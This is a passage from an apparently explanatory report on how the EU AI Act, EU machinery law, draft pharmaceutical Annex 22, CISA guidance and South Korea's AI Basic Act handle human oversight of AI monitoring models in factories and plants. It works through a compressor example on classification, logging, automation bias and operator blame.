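Even this distinction does not fit every example. The Commission treats a model that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk, although it calls the model an additional safeguard, comparable to an emergency button. It also treats a model that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water as high-risk, whether or not the model acts on the prediction. Yet patrol robots in heating plants are out of scope because they can only detect problems. The bridge and the water supply may have no other protection against these dangers,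 but the Commission doesn't give that as its reason.

The reasoning on outage warnings is also incomplete. A false warning may not cause an outage, but failing to warn of one can leave the operator unprepared. The draft chapter on regulated products, by contrast, counts missed faults as failures. In Dixon and Wickens's experiments, people tended to check the data less when an aid rarely missed anything. Operators could therefore come to rely mainly on a warning system that began as one precaution among several, even though its official purpose never changed.

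Another out-of-scope example is a system that forecasts grid imbalances, for instance for 15-minute intervals, under the supervision of a human worker. The European Commission accepts that errors in these forecasts could affect the grid's stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it still excludes the system because it sees no direct link to potential harm. Much therefore depends on the word "direct", and a grid company that relied on the difference between "supporting" and "enriching" would have a weak argument. It would do better to document which independent safeguards remain when the model is wrong or produces no output, and to check its conclusion against the final guidelines.

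### Software that assigns work or rates workers

The employment entry in Annex III can apply to any factory, regardless of how safe its equipment is. Besides recruitment, promotion and dismissal, it covers AI systems intended to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour.

A scheduling model that assigns jobs by delivery date and machine availability does not fit this description, but one that gives difficult welds to the people with the lowest reject rates probably does. Similarly, a camera system that sorts circuit boards evaluates the boards, but a version that also ranks assemblers by the defects they leave evaluates people too.

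Warehouse managers criticised Amazon's staffing software for ignoring differences in what individual workers could physically do. If a company used similar software in the EU, taking those differences into account might improve its staffing plans but, by the same reasoning, would also make high-risk status more likely.

Some methods for checking human oversight could themselves involve high-risk AI systems. Amazu and colleagues used logged behaviour to predict whether people would handle a simulated fault successfully. A plant that used such a model to watch named operators would be monitoring their performance. Counting by hand how many planted errors a team caught would not involve an AI system.

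Providers of such software will rarely be able to use the exemption for limited tasks, because it never applies to profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, including their performance at work. An operator's response times are personal data if the records identify the operator, but compressor vibration readings are not. Providers can't avoid this restriction by splitting the software into modules, because the European Commission treats the modules as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about an individual.

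### Classifying the compressor model

In the original example, an independent safety system shuts down the compressor if vibration gets too high. Suppose the supplier sells the monitoring model as a way to avoid lost production. The model is then probably not a safety component, because if it misses a failing bearing, the safety system stops the compressor before anyone is in danger. The bearing may still be ruined, and the reactor may stand idle for days.

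Some doubt remains because the July exclusion mentions performance optimisation and service efficiency but not maintenance, and a ruined bearing is damage to property. If the supplier promises in its brochure that the model prevents gas releases, it has given the model a safety function, even though the plant has a trip.

Suppose that no trip acts in time, that a bearing failure could release flammable gas, and that the plant relies on the model's warning and the operator's response. A missed fault would endanger people, so the model is a safety component regardless of what its supplier calls it. It is high-risk only if the product also needs third-party assessment. A compressor is a machine, and machinery law requires this assessment only for certain machines and components.

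If the compressor or the model is among them, the oversight requirements will come through the Machinery Regulation. If the model is instead a safety component of pressure equipment or explosion protection that needs third-party assessment, the AI Act's own requirements apply from August 2028. Otherwise, the model falls outside the high-risk rules even though people's safety depends on it, and any oversight requirement has to come from general workplace and process safety law.

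The chemical plant uses gas in a reactor and does not supply it to the public, so Annex III does not apply to its compressor. Annex III could apply to the same compressor in a gas network.

| Where the model is used | With an independent shutdown system | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Compressor covered only by machinery law | Probably not high-risk | High-risk if third-party assessment is necessary; duties come through machinery law |
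| Pressure equipment or explosion protection that needs third-party assessment | Probably not high-risk if the model only serves production | High-risk; AI Act duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Gas network run by a designated critical entity | Probably not high-risk, like the pipeline example | Probably high-risk; AI Act duties from 2 December 2027 |

These answers assume that the provider has not advertised a safety purpose and that the older-system exemption does not apply. High-risk status is not a substitute for an independent shutdown (a trip). The law is most likely to require human oversight in plants without a trip, where a late or mistaken human response can also do the most harm. Installing a suitable trip would make the plant safer and might take the model out of the high-risk class.

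The classification can also change after the sale. A supplier's instructions could limit the model to compressors with an independent trip. A plant that then removed the trip and relied on the model, or connected the model to the shutdown controls, might be changing the intended purpose. Where such a change makes a system high-risk, European Commission guidance points to Article 25 of the Act, under which the plant can take on the provider's obligations.

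## What does the EU AI Act require of suppliers and plants?

Under the EU AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and the plant must assign people who can do so. The Act describes what these people should be able to understand and do, but it doesn't set a level of performance for them to reach. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, the July 2026 changes left the main oversight articles unchanged.

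Assume that the compressor model is high-risk, as it probably would be in a public gas network with no independent shutdown system.

### Logs and instructions

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to help people recognise dangerous situations and significant changes to the system, and let the supplier and the plant monitor how it works. The Act specifies the log's contents only for remote biometric identification, where they include who checked each result. A compressor log that recorded every warning but not what the operator did about it might therefore comply, although nobody could use it to judge the operators' decisions. Following AESIA's advice to record both the system's proposal and the person's final action would fill this gap.

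The supplier and the plant must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. For the compressor, six months is too short. A bearing fault occurs in one of every 1,000 eight-hour shifts, and six months contain only about 550 shifts, so there is a 58% chance that the log includes no fault. The plant could count the false warnings, about 27 of them, but could learn almost nothing about how often the model misses a fault. Because the period has to suit the system's purpose, there is a good case for keeping these logs for several years.

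Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the plant to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with clear and complete instructions that state its purpose, its tested accuracy, conditions that could reduce this accuracy, foreseeable risks and the oversight measures. The supplier must also describe any changes it has already planned, which matters if it will retrain the model regularly.

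The compressor's manual might state that the model catches 95% of faults, flags 5% of normal shifts and was trained only on loads above 60%. The Act doesn't prescribe a measure of accuracy, so the supplier could instead write "95% accurate" and leave out the share of warnings that are real. The supplier can't calculate this share without knowing how often the plant's bearings fail, but it could include a table that lets the plant look up the share for its own failure rate. The Act supports this, since it requires instructions to be relevant and comprehensible to the deployer.

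### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 covers the design of the system. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so lost production alone is not a risk it has to address. The supplier can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the plant to carry out, or both. The measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Article 14(4) lists five things that the people overseeing the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

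| Ability | What the compressor's operators would need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | A manual with error rates and the loads covered, and a screen that shows when a sensor fails or the load is outside that range |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Practice with wrong warnings and missed faults, and a display of what technicians found after recent warnings |
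| Interpret the output correctly | The bearing concerned, the readings that changed, their normal values and what "within eight hours" means |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A control for rejecting the warning, and a load control that works whatever the model recommends |
| Intervene in the system, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | A way to switch the model off, a clear sign that it is off, and a procedure for watching the bearings without it |

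Malfunctions are hard to notice in a system that rarely gives warnings. If the compressor model stopped receiving data, a screen that showed only warnings would look the same as when nothing was wrong. The frozen gauge at Buncefield looked normal in a similar way. Showing the time of the last reading would be a simple remedy.

The provision on automation bias is the most weakly worded of the five. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires suppliers to enable awareness of the bias but doesn't explicitly require them to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that suppliers will only add a notice. In Manzey's life-support experiment, many participants followed a wrong diagnosis despite a similar warning. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that suppliers should have to take measures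 that make the bias less likely, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

The Act also doesn't mention other biases, such as algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that suppliers may therefore encourage people to doubt the system too much, which would harm the plant when they reject correct predictions. The compressor's operators already have good reason to doubt its warnings, since most are false. A reminder to be sceptical could make them ignore the real one. It would probably be more useful to remind them that the model misses one fault in 20, so the bearings may be faulty even when the screen shows no warning.

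AESIA suggests helping people interpret outputs with counterfactuals and with explanations in the user's own language that go from the general to the particular. However, operators could mistake a counterfactual for advice.

As long as the model only gives advice, the operator can disregard a warning by leaving the load unchanged. If the software reduced the load automatically after ten minutes, the operator would need a button to cancel the reduction and a separate way to restore the load afterwards. The Act also requires that people be able to decide not to use the system in any particular situation, so a plant rule that operators must follow every warning would conflict with Article 14.

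The stop button in Article 14 stops the AI system, not the compressor, and the safe state mentioned in that article is also a state of the AI system. AESIA recommends that every system have a means of immediate deactivation, and mentions a continuity plan for restoring the process the system supports. In a plant, such a plan could include more frequent rounds with a hand-held meter.

### What the plant has to do

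Article 26 requires the plant to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. On a night shift, competence would include the ability to read a vibration trend. Authority would mean that the operator can keep the compressor at full load, or stop it, without waiting for a manager. Support could be a technician with a hand-held meter. If technicians work only during the day, even a well-trained operator can't check most of the warnings that come at night.

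Formal authority is probably not enough. If managers discouraged overrides, as some did at the Polish job centres, a plant would find it hard to argue that its operators had the authority the Act requires.

The plant must also use the system according to the instructions and monitor how it works. To the extent that the plant controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the plant moves a vibration sensor, for example, it has to consider whether the readings still suit the model.

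If the plant has reason to believe that the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. It must also report serious incidents immediately. These include serious harm to property as well as to people, so a missed fault that wrecks the compressor could count.

Only the supplier has an explicit duty concerning automation bias, although the plant controls many of its causes, including workload, training and working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that Article 26, read with Article 14, obliges deployers to raise awareness of the bias wherever they control its causes, but Article 26 itself does not mention the bias.

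### Transparency and disclosure

The EU AI Act's articles on high-risk systems require transparency so that the operator knows what a warning means and how far to trust it, and can then decide whether to reject it.

Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk, and mainly requires that people be told when they are dealing with AI. Providers must make sure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system such as a chatbot, unless this is obvious, and must mark artificially generated content. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some other uses. A control-room assistant that answers questions in ordinary language might need a notice saying that it is AI. Operators would then know where the advice came from, but the notice would not give them evidence that the advice was right or a control for rejecting it.

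Some of the plant's duties under Article 26 are also limited to disclosure. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer has to inform workers' representatives and the workers who will be subject to it. If software assigns difficult welds according to each person's reject rate, the plant has to tell the welders, but this duty alone doesn't allow them to change an assignment.

### Systems that are not high-risk

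Most forecasting and monitoring models in factories fall outside Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26. The main remaining duty is AI literacy under Article 4, which covers the staff of suppliers and deployers and other people who use AI systems on their behalf. The original article required companies to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the July amendments, they must take measures to support its development but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

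The measures still have to take account of people's knowledge and experience and how they will use the system. For example, training might teach an energy planner what a forecast range means, or a compressor operator why most warnings from a good model can be false. A plant that took no measures would breach the article, but a plant probably would not breach it just because its training failed to make operators less prone to automation bias.

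The Act also bans some uses of AI. For example, a plant may not use it to infer operators' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons.

Neither Article 4 nor Article 50 requires that the operator of an ordinary monitoring model get an override control or a useful manual. The plant can ask for both in the purchase contract, and the list in Article 13 is a good starting point.

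### No required success rate

The only number that applies to the compressor in Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 is the six-month period for keeping logs. The other duties depend on words such as "effectively", "appropriate", "sufficiently" and "necessary". The Act does not specify what share of wrong predictions operators must catch, how quickly they must respond or how many false warnings they can reasonably handle in a shift. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, also without a figure, and requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

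Some flexibility makes sense because the same figure would not suit every use. Catching 95% of wrong predictions might be more than enough if a mistake only reduces production for an hour, but far too little if it could release gas. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that measures fixed in advance for all systems could miss important features of the context.

However, without a figure it's unclear how thoroughly anyone has to test oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes approaches ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on how well oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the compressor's screen has a button for rejecting warnings, but checking whether operators reject the right warnings requires a test with operators.

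Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law already implies some assessment of this kind, because the requirement of effective oversight becomes meaningless if a supplier never finds out whether its measures make people aware of automation bias. Authorities can also ask a supplier to demonstrate that its system complies. This reading of the law is reasonable, but the Act does not prescribe a method, a number of participants or a pass mark.

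Proving a violation after an accident would be difficult too. One wrong decision rarely shows that automation bias caused it, because researchers normally need many decisions to detect a bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review the working conditions and records, for instance by checking time stamps for signs of inattention. In many fields, nobody knows the right answer either, such as which applicants a fair selection would have invited to an interview. Plants have an advantage because a technician can open the machine and look at the bearing. A plant that has measured its operators' catch rate and needless override rate in drills would have much better evidence than one that has only training certificates.

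### The draft standard and the Spanish guidance

European technical standards should make these duties more precise. If a supplier follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, but only once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal.

The standard on oversight is still a draft. Logging, transparency and human oversight were originally in one document, which is now in three parts under the title *AI trustworthiness framework*. Part 1, on logging, is from CEN, one of the European standards bodies, which submitted it for public comment on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after the due date. Part 2, from CEN/CENELEC, covers transparency.

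Part 3 covers human oversight. DIN, the German standards body, published its draft edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. Suppliers can use the draft to prepare, but it doesn't yet give them a presumption of compliance.

The draft's table of contents lists clauses on several subjects that Article 14 leaves out, including reaction time, overload, and situations in which a person technically cannot intervene in real time. One clause covers testing for automation bias, whereas the Act mentions only awareness of it. The draft also distinguishes between reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening after an alert and monitoring continuously. The compressor operator's response to a warning would presumably count as intervening after an alert, and an engineer's monthly comparison of warnings with repairs as reviewing outputs afterwards. When the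 final version appears, plants should check whether it sets a time limit and a pass mark for the bias test or leaves both to the supplier.

Laux and Ruschemeier would go further and have the standards refer to the current state of research on how people interact with AI, including all relevant biases, so that the requirements change as the research does. A simple notice would then be harder to justify, given the experimental evidence against relying on one, but suppliers would have to keep up with a field in which many findings are uncertain.

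Until the standard is ready, AESIA's guidance offers more practical detail, although it is not binding and its December 2025 version predates the July amendments. For high-risk systems, it usually recommends that a person approve each action before it takes effect, even when there are many actions. It advises against relying on later correction because some harm is hard to reverse. It also recommends training everyone who works with the system and then evaluating what they have learned.

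The guide's worked examples are an insulin pump and a system for granting social aid. In both, a person has time to review a proposal before it takes effect. In a plant, waiting for approval could be more dangerous than acting on a wrong output, such as when a system must stop a robot because a person has entered its cell. Article 14 allows for this difference because it requires oversight to suit the risks and the context.

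### Can people do what the law expects?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, guidelines and other documents, including the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green concludes that people cannot reliably provide the oversight any of these approaches assumes.

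Green draws on much of the research on automation bias, overrides and explanations covered in the earlier sections. Green also repeats Bainbridge's point about asking people to check a system that outperforms them, and adds that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one unaided.

Green also argues that ineffective oversight rules do harm, because they make a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to use. If officials trust an algorithm so little that they want people to override it often, they should improve it or stop using it. Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to show by experiment that people can oversee it. The experiments could start with laypeople and continue with the professionals who would use the system. The public, or a body accountable to it, would have to approve the agency's report before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

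Green writes mainly about governments but considers much of the analysis relevant elsewhere. Some of it applies less to plants, because a technician can usually establish whether a bearing was worn, while a judge deciding on bail must weigh conflicting values. People can also oversee AI well when they have something to check, as the Siemens inspectors with heatmaps did, but radiologists with the same kind of help were much worse at catching wrong predictions. These results are a strong reason to test each system with the people who will use it, though they don't support Green's general pessimism.

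The Act meets part of the objection. Human oversight is only one of its requirements for high-risk systems, and it applies particularly to risks that remain after the supplier has met the others. A supplier therefore can't excuse an inaccurate model by saying that an operator will check it. The duties on design and staffing also address some reasons oversight fails, such as an unreadable screen or an untrained operator. But the Act doesn't expressly require evidence, before a particular system is adopted, that people can oversee it, which Green considers essential. The Act imposes that duty only if the word "effectively" implies it, as Laux and Ruschemeier argue.

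### Who takes the blame?

An operator may be blamed for an accident they could not realistically have prevented. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) illustrates this with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission found that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

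Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they had no direct reading of the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored repeated problems with the filters, one of which clogged that night and started the accident. Focusing on the operators drew attention away from the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

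A law that requires human oversight could put more people in this position, because the plant has to name someone as the overseer. The Spanish guidance shows how easily this can happen. In its advice on automation bias, AESIA assigns final responsibility for a prediction or decision to the people who interact with the system, but elsewhere it assigns final responsibility to those in charge at the provider and the deployer.

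The AI Act supports the second view. Articles 14 and 26 impose duties on companies, and neither makes the operator personally responsible for catching the system's errors. Suppliers must allow for foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include misuse resulting from foreseeable human behaviour. They can therefore expect some tired operators to accept warnings without checking them. If the operator had no training or no working control, the failure lies first with the plant or the supplier.

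These duties don't fully protect the operator, because the supplier may leave some oversight measures to the plant. Suppose the compressor's manual tells operators to confirm every warning with a hand-held meter within ten minutes, but no technician works at night. The supplier has specified a measure and the plant has named an overseer. After an accident, both can point out that the operator didn't follow the procedure, even though the plant didn't provide the support needed to follow it. The draft standard's clauses on when suppliers may leave measures to the plant, and on limits to the remaining risk, could make it harder to shift responsibility to the operator in this way.

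If the logs include the other alarms on the screen, the time available and the operator's call for a technician, they might show that checking the warning was impossible. The same accident would look like carelessness if the system recorded only the warning and the operator's click on "reject". Article 12 doesn't specify which of these details the system must record, so operators and their representatives have good reason to ask what it will record before the plant starts using it.

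## What do other rules for factories and plants require?

Production rules outside the EU AI Act differ in whether they mainly regulate the machine, the model or the people in charge. EU machinery law requires manufacturers to build machines that people can correct and stop. Draft EU rules for medicine factories restrict which models a plant may use and, in some cases, expect the plant to monitor how well people check those models. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires notices and human supervision, but its list of high-impact uses leaves out most manufacturing. Guidance from US, Australian and other cybersecurity agencies gives the most practical advice on running AI in a plant, but it is voluntary.

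Of the four, only the Korean Act already imposes duties on companies. The new machinery rules start in January 2027, and the rules for medicine factories are still a draft.

### Machines that can learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. It mainly binds manufacturers, including plants that build machines for their own use. Plants that only buy and use machines get most of their duties from other laws, such as national rules on protecting workers.

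The Regulation also covers software sold separately as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. A monitoring model that protects only a compressor's bearing would therefore not qualify, although danger to property alone can be enough under the AI Act.

Extra requirements apply to control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy. A model that keeps learning from the plant's data clearly fits this description. It is less clear whether a model that the supplier trained once and then froze also fits, and the Regulation's definitions don't explain the phrase.

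The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of product that must undergo third-party assessment. Two involve machine learning: safety components with self-evolving behaviour, and machinery with such systems built in. The other four include vehicle lifts and guards for transmission shafts, but not ordinary compressors. A model on a compressor that no longer learns might therefore not need third-party assessment, and so might not count as high-risk under the AI Act, even if people's safety depended on the model.

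Manufacturers must design self-evolving control systems so that the machine stays within its defined task and movement space and people can correct it at all times to keep it safe. Where relevant, the machine must also give operators an understandable explanation of what it will do and why. These requirements would hardly affect the compressor model as first described, because it has no connection to the controls, but they could apply to a version that reduced the load by itself.

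The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor an operator may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. An operator can therefore reject a model's recommendation but should not be able to raise the trip point to keep production running.

The Regulation requires stop controls that act on the machine, whereas the AI Act's stop button halts the AI system. Every workstation needs a control that stops some or all of the machine's functions, depending on the hazards. Manufacturers may use an emergency stop only as a backup to other safeguards, and where a machine needs one, the stop must work in every operating mode. A machine with an unconnected emergency stop, like the one on the Buncefield screen, would break this rule.

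Some of the general design rules match the findings of research on automation. Manufacturers must reduce operators' fatigue and stress as far as possible, partly by avoiding monitoring that requires long concentration. They must also ensure that reasonably foreseeable human errors do not lead to hazardous situations. Given the experiments on automation bias, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that it could not foresee an operator following a wrong diagnosis. The rule on foreseeable errors protects people more than the AI Act's provision on awareness of automation bias, because the machine has to remain safe even when the operator makes the mistake.

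The Regulation requires self-evolving systems to be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of their safety software, and these data must be kept for one year. A second log, covering interventions and versions of the safety software, must be kept for five years after each upload. "Interventions" here seems to mean changes to the software rather than overrides. Both records are only for proving compliance when an authority asks. For the compressor, there is still a 33% chance that a year's data contain no bearing fault, so a plant that wants to judge its operators' decisions needs its own, longer records.

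The European Commission has to add design requirements from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. These should cover matters the regulation barely addresses now, such as interpreting a model's output and staying aware of automation bias. Until machinery has its own AI standards, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union allow manufacturers to rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act. The draft standard on human oversight could therefore affect the design of machines to which most of the AI Act no longer directly applies.

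### Medicine factories

PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a July 2025 draft on AI in medicine manufacturing, would require manufacturers of medicines and their active substances to review a model's test documents even if a supplier trained and tested it. PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, and the European Commission jointly consulted on the draft. The annex would become part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, which inspectors use to assess medicine factories.

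The draft covers machine-learning models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A camera system that rejects cracked vials would be critical, while a forecast of next month's orders normally would not.

Under the draft, plants should use only static, deterministic models in critical applications. A static model does not learn during use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input, though that output can be a probability. This rules out generative AI and language models for critical tasks, along with the continuously learning models for which the Machinery Regulation has special rules. Plants may use language models for other tasks if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

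Before testing a permitted model, the plant must choose measures of success and set pass marks at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. Suppose human inspectors reject 99% of defective vials. By the calculation used earlier for planted errors, the model would have to reject about 300 defective vials without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it does as well. If the plant sets the same target separately for cracks, particles and faulty stoppers, it needs about 300 vials with each defect.

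The plant should also record which features led to each test result, for example with SHAP values or heatmaps, and review them before approving the model. These explanations are for specialists judging the model, not for an operator judging one prediction. This review could expose a model that had learned the wrong signs, as in the bearing study described earlier. The plant should consider having the model output "undecided" when its confidence is very low.

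The most unusual PIC/S provision applies to plants that test a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision. These plants would have to define the operator's responsibility and monitor the operator's training and "consistent performance", as they would for any other manual process. They should also keep records of the human review, which may have to cover every output if the process is critical and the testing was light. Plants could collect evidence of consistent performance by putting marked defective vials on the line, much like the circuit board test suggested earlier.

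In effect, the draft doesn't let a plant rely on people to catch a model's mistakes instead of testing the model. However, it requires the extra monitoring only when the plant has reduced its testing. Even a fully tested model could produce worse results once people start overruling it. At Siemens, inspectors who saw only a quality score did worse than the AI alone. The draft does not expressly require a plant to test the person and the model together.

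The limits on models may change. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, asked for the final text to allow continuously learning and probabilistic models in critical applications and to set expectations for their use. *Good manufacturing practice*, a page from the EU medicines agency (EMA) on a workshop held in June and July 2026, reports that the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI. The agency asked experts how much human oversight would still be necessary if software safeguards restricted such a model, and whether that oversight would be enough. It also asked whether some critical decisions should remain off limits to these models regardless of the safeguards.

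EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, give early 2027 as the planned publication date. In November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) still called the annex a draft, so plants should not treat the ban or the monitoring duty as final.

The US medicines regulator, the FDA, has put more weight on human review. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) describes an April warning letter to a company that had used AI to write specifications, procedures and production records. The FDA told the company that an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The letter doesn't specify how thorough each review must be, so a person who clears hundreds of documents a day could comply with the wording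 and still miss most errors. The European draft's monitoring of operators might detect this problem.

### Voluntary guidance for industrial control systems

The guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is for organisations that run critical infrastructure, and it creates no legal duties. It focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents used with industrial equipment, although plants can also apply it to older statistical software.

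The agencies state that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the physical safety of the plant. Their advice against letting language models make safety decisions resembles the draft Annex 22's restriction, but is narrower. A plant could follow it and still let a language model summarise past alarms, as the assistant at Port Arthur can, provided the operator does not treat the summary as a safety decision. The agencies recommend regular updates and testing, first away from production and then under more realistic conditions, rather than limiting plants to static models.

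For systems that only advise, they suggest putting the recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. This works well for a proposal to replace a generator bearing next month but would be useless for a warning that gives the operator 12 minutes to respond. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they recommend adding points at which a person must intervene, for instance when the process crosses a safety threshold or another sensor gives a conflicting reading.

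CISA also tells plants to compare a model's false alarms with the base rate of real events, as in the compressor calculation. In the agencies' fictional generator project, false alarms must be rare, and alarms must give operators enough context to act.

Plants should decide in advance when to stop using the AI, for example when its output falls below a performance or safety threshold, and how to return to ordinary automation or manual control. The agencies warn that operators may have lost the skills needed for manual control. They advise plants to maintain those skills and to write procedures for normal operation, interventions and incidents. They also want purchase contracts to specify when the operator can disable AI features, and suppliers to report signs that a system can give improper advice.

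The recommended log contains the model's inputs, outputs and time stamps, and identifies the AI separately from human users and other machines. Investigators could then tell whether a person or the AI had changed a setting. The recommended log does not include the operator's response to advice, so a plant should add it. The agencies also recommend tracking how effective the AI is, but they do not ask plants to measure how many of its errors operators catch.

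### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It places duties on AI business operators, which are companies that develop AI or use it to provide products or services. A plant that buys a monitoring model for its own production would probably count as a user under the Act, so most of the duties would fall on its supplier.

The Act calls a system high-impact if it may seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights and is used in a listed area, such as energy supply, the production of drinking water or the operation of nuclear facilities. Manufacturing in general is not on the list, though the government can add areas by decree. A model that helps run a waterworks could be high-impact, but one that forecasts a steelworks' own electricity use would not be. The list also covers assessments with a major effect on a person's rights,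 such as hiring decisions, so software that evaluates factory workers could fall under it even if the production models do not.

Providers must tell users in advance when a product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI, and must label generated content. The notice requirement also covers generative AI outside the listed areas, so it could apply to a language-model assistant in an ordinary factory. As under the AI Act, the notice would not help an operator judge a particular warning.

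For high-impact systems, the Act requires the company, besides giving notice, to manage risks, protect users and arrange for people to manage and supervise the system. The company must also be able to explain, as far as technically possible, the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data. It must keep records of what it did to make the system safe and reliable.

The Act does not define what a supervisor must be able to do, how much time they need or how often they must be right, though the science ministry can specify measures and recommend them to companies. A company can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) for failing to give the required notice, but it can be fined for poor supervision only if it ignores an order to correct the problem. The government announced a grace period of at least a year for fines.

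### Which rules test whether the human check works?

The table compares what the four sets of rules require or recommend for the systems they cover.

| Rules | Limits on the model | What people must be able to do | Evidence about operators | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Must stay within its task and movement space | Understand planned actions, correct the machine and stop it | No test, but foreseeable human errors must not create hazards | Safety decisions for one year, software versions for five |
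| Draft Annex 22 | Only static, deterministic models in critical uses | Carry out their defined part of the decision, which may include reviewing every output | Monitoring of performance if the plant tested the model less | Tests of the model and, with reduced testing, human reviews |
| CISA guidance | No safety decisions by language models, limited active control | Check outputs against other sensors and run the plant without AI | None specified | Inputs, outputs and time stamps |
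| Korean AI Basic Act | None in the duties described here | Supervise high-impact systems | None specified | Documents on safety and reliability measures |

Limits on AI models make them more predictable but don't ensure that their advice is useful. Even if the compressor model were static and deterministic, 98% of its warnings would still be false.

A company can also meet a duty to put a person in charge without showing that the person can do the job. Suppose an operator accepts every warning without looking at the readings. Under the Korean Act, a supplier could still point to its notice and its named supervisor, and under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer could still show that the stop control works. Only the draft Annex 22 would expect the plant to check for this behaviour, and only if the plant had relied on the operator to make up for lighter testing of the model.
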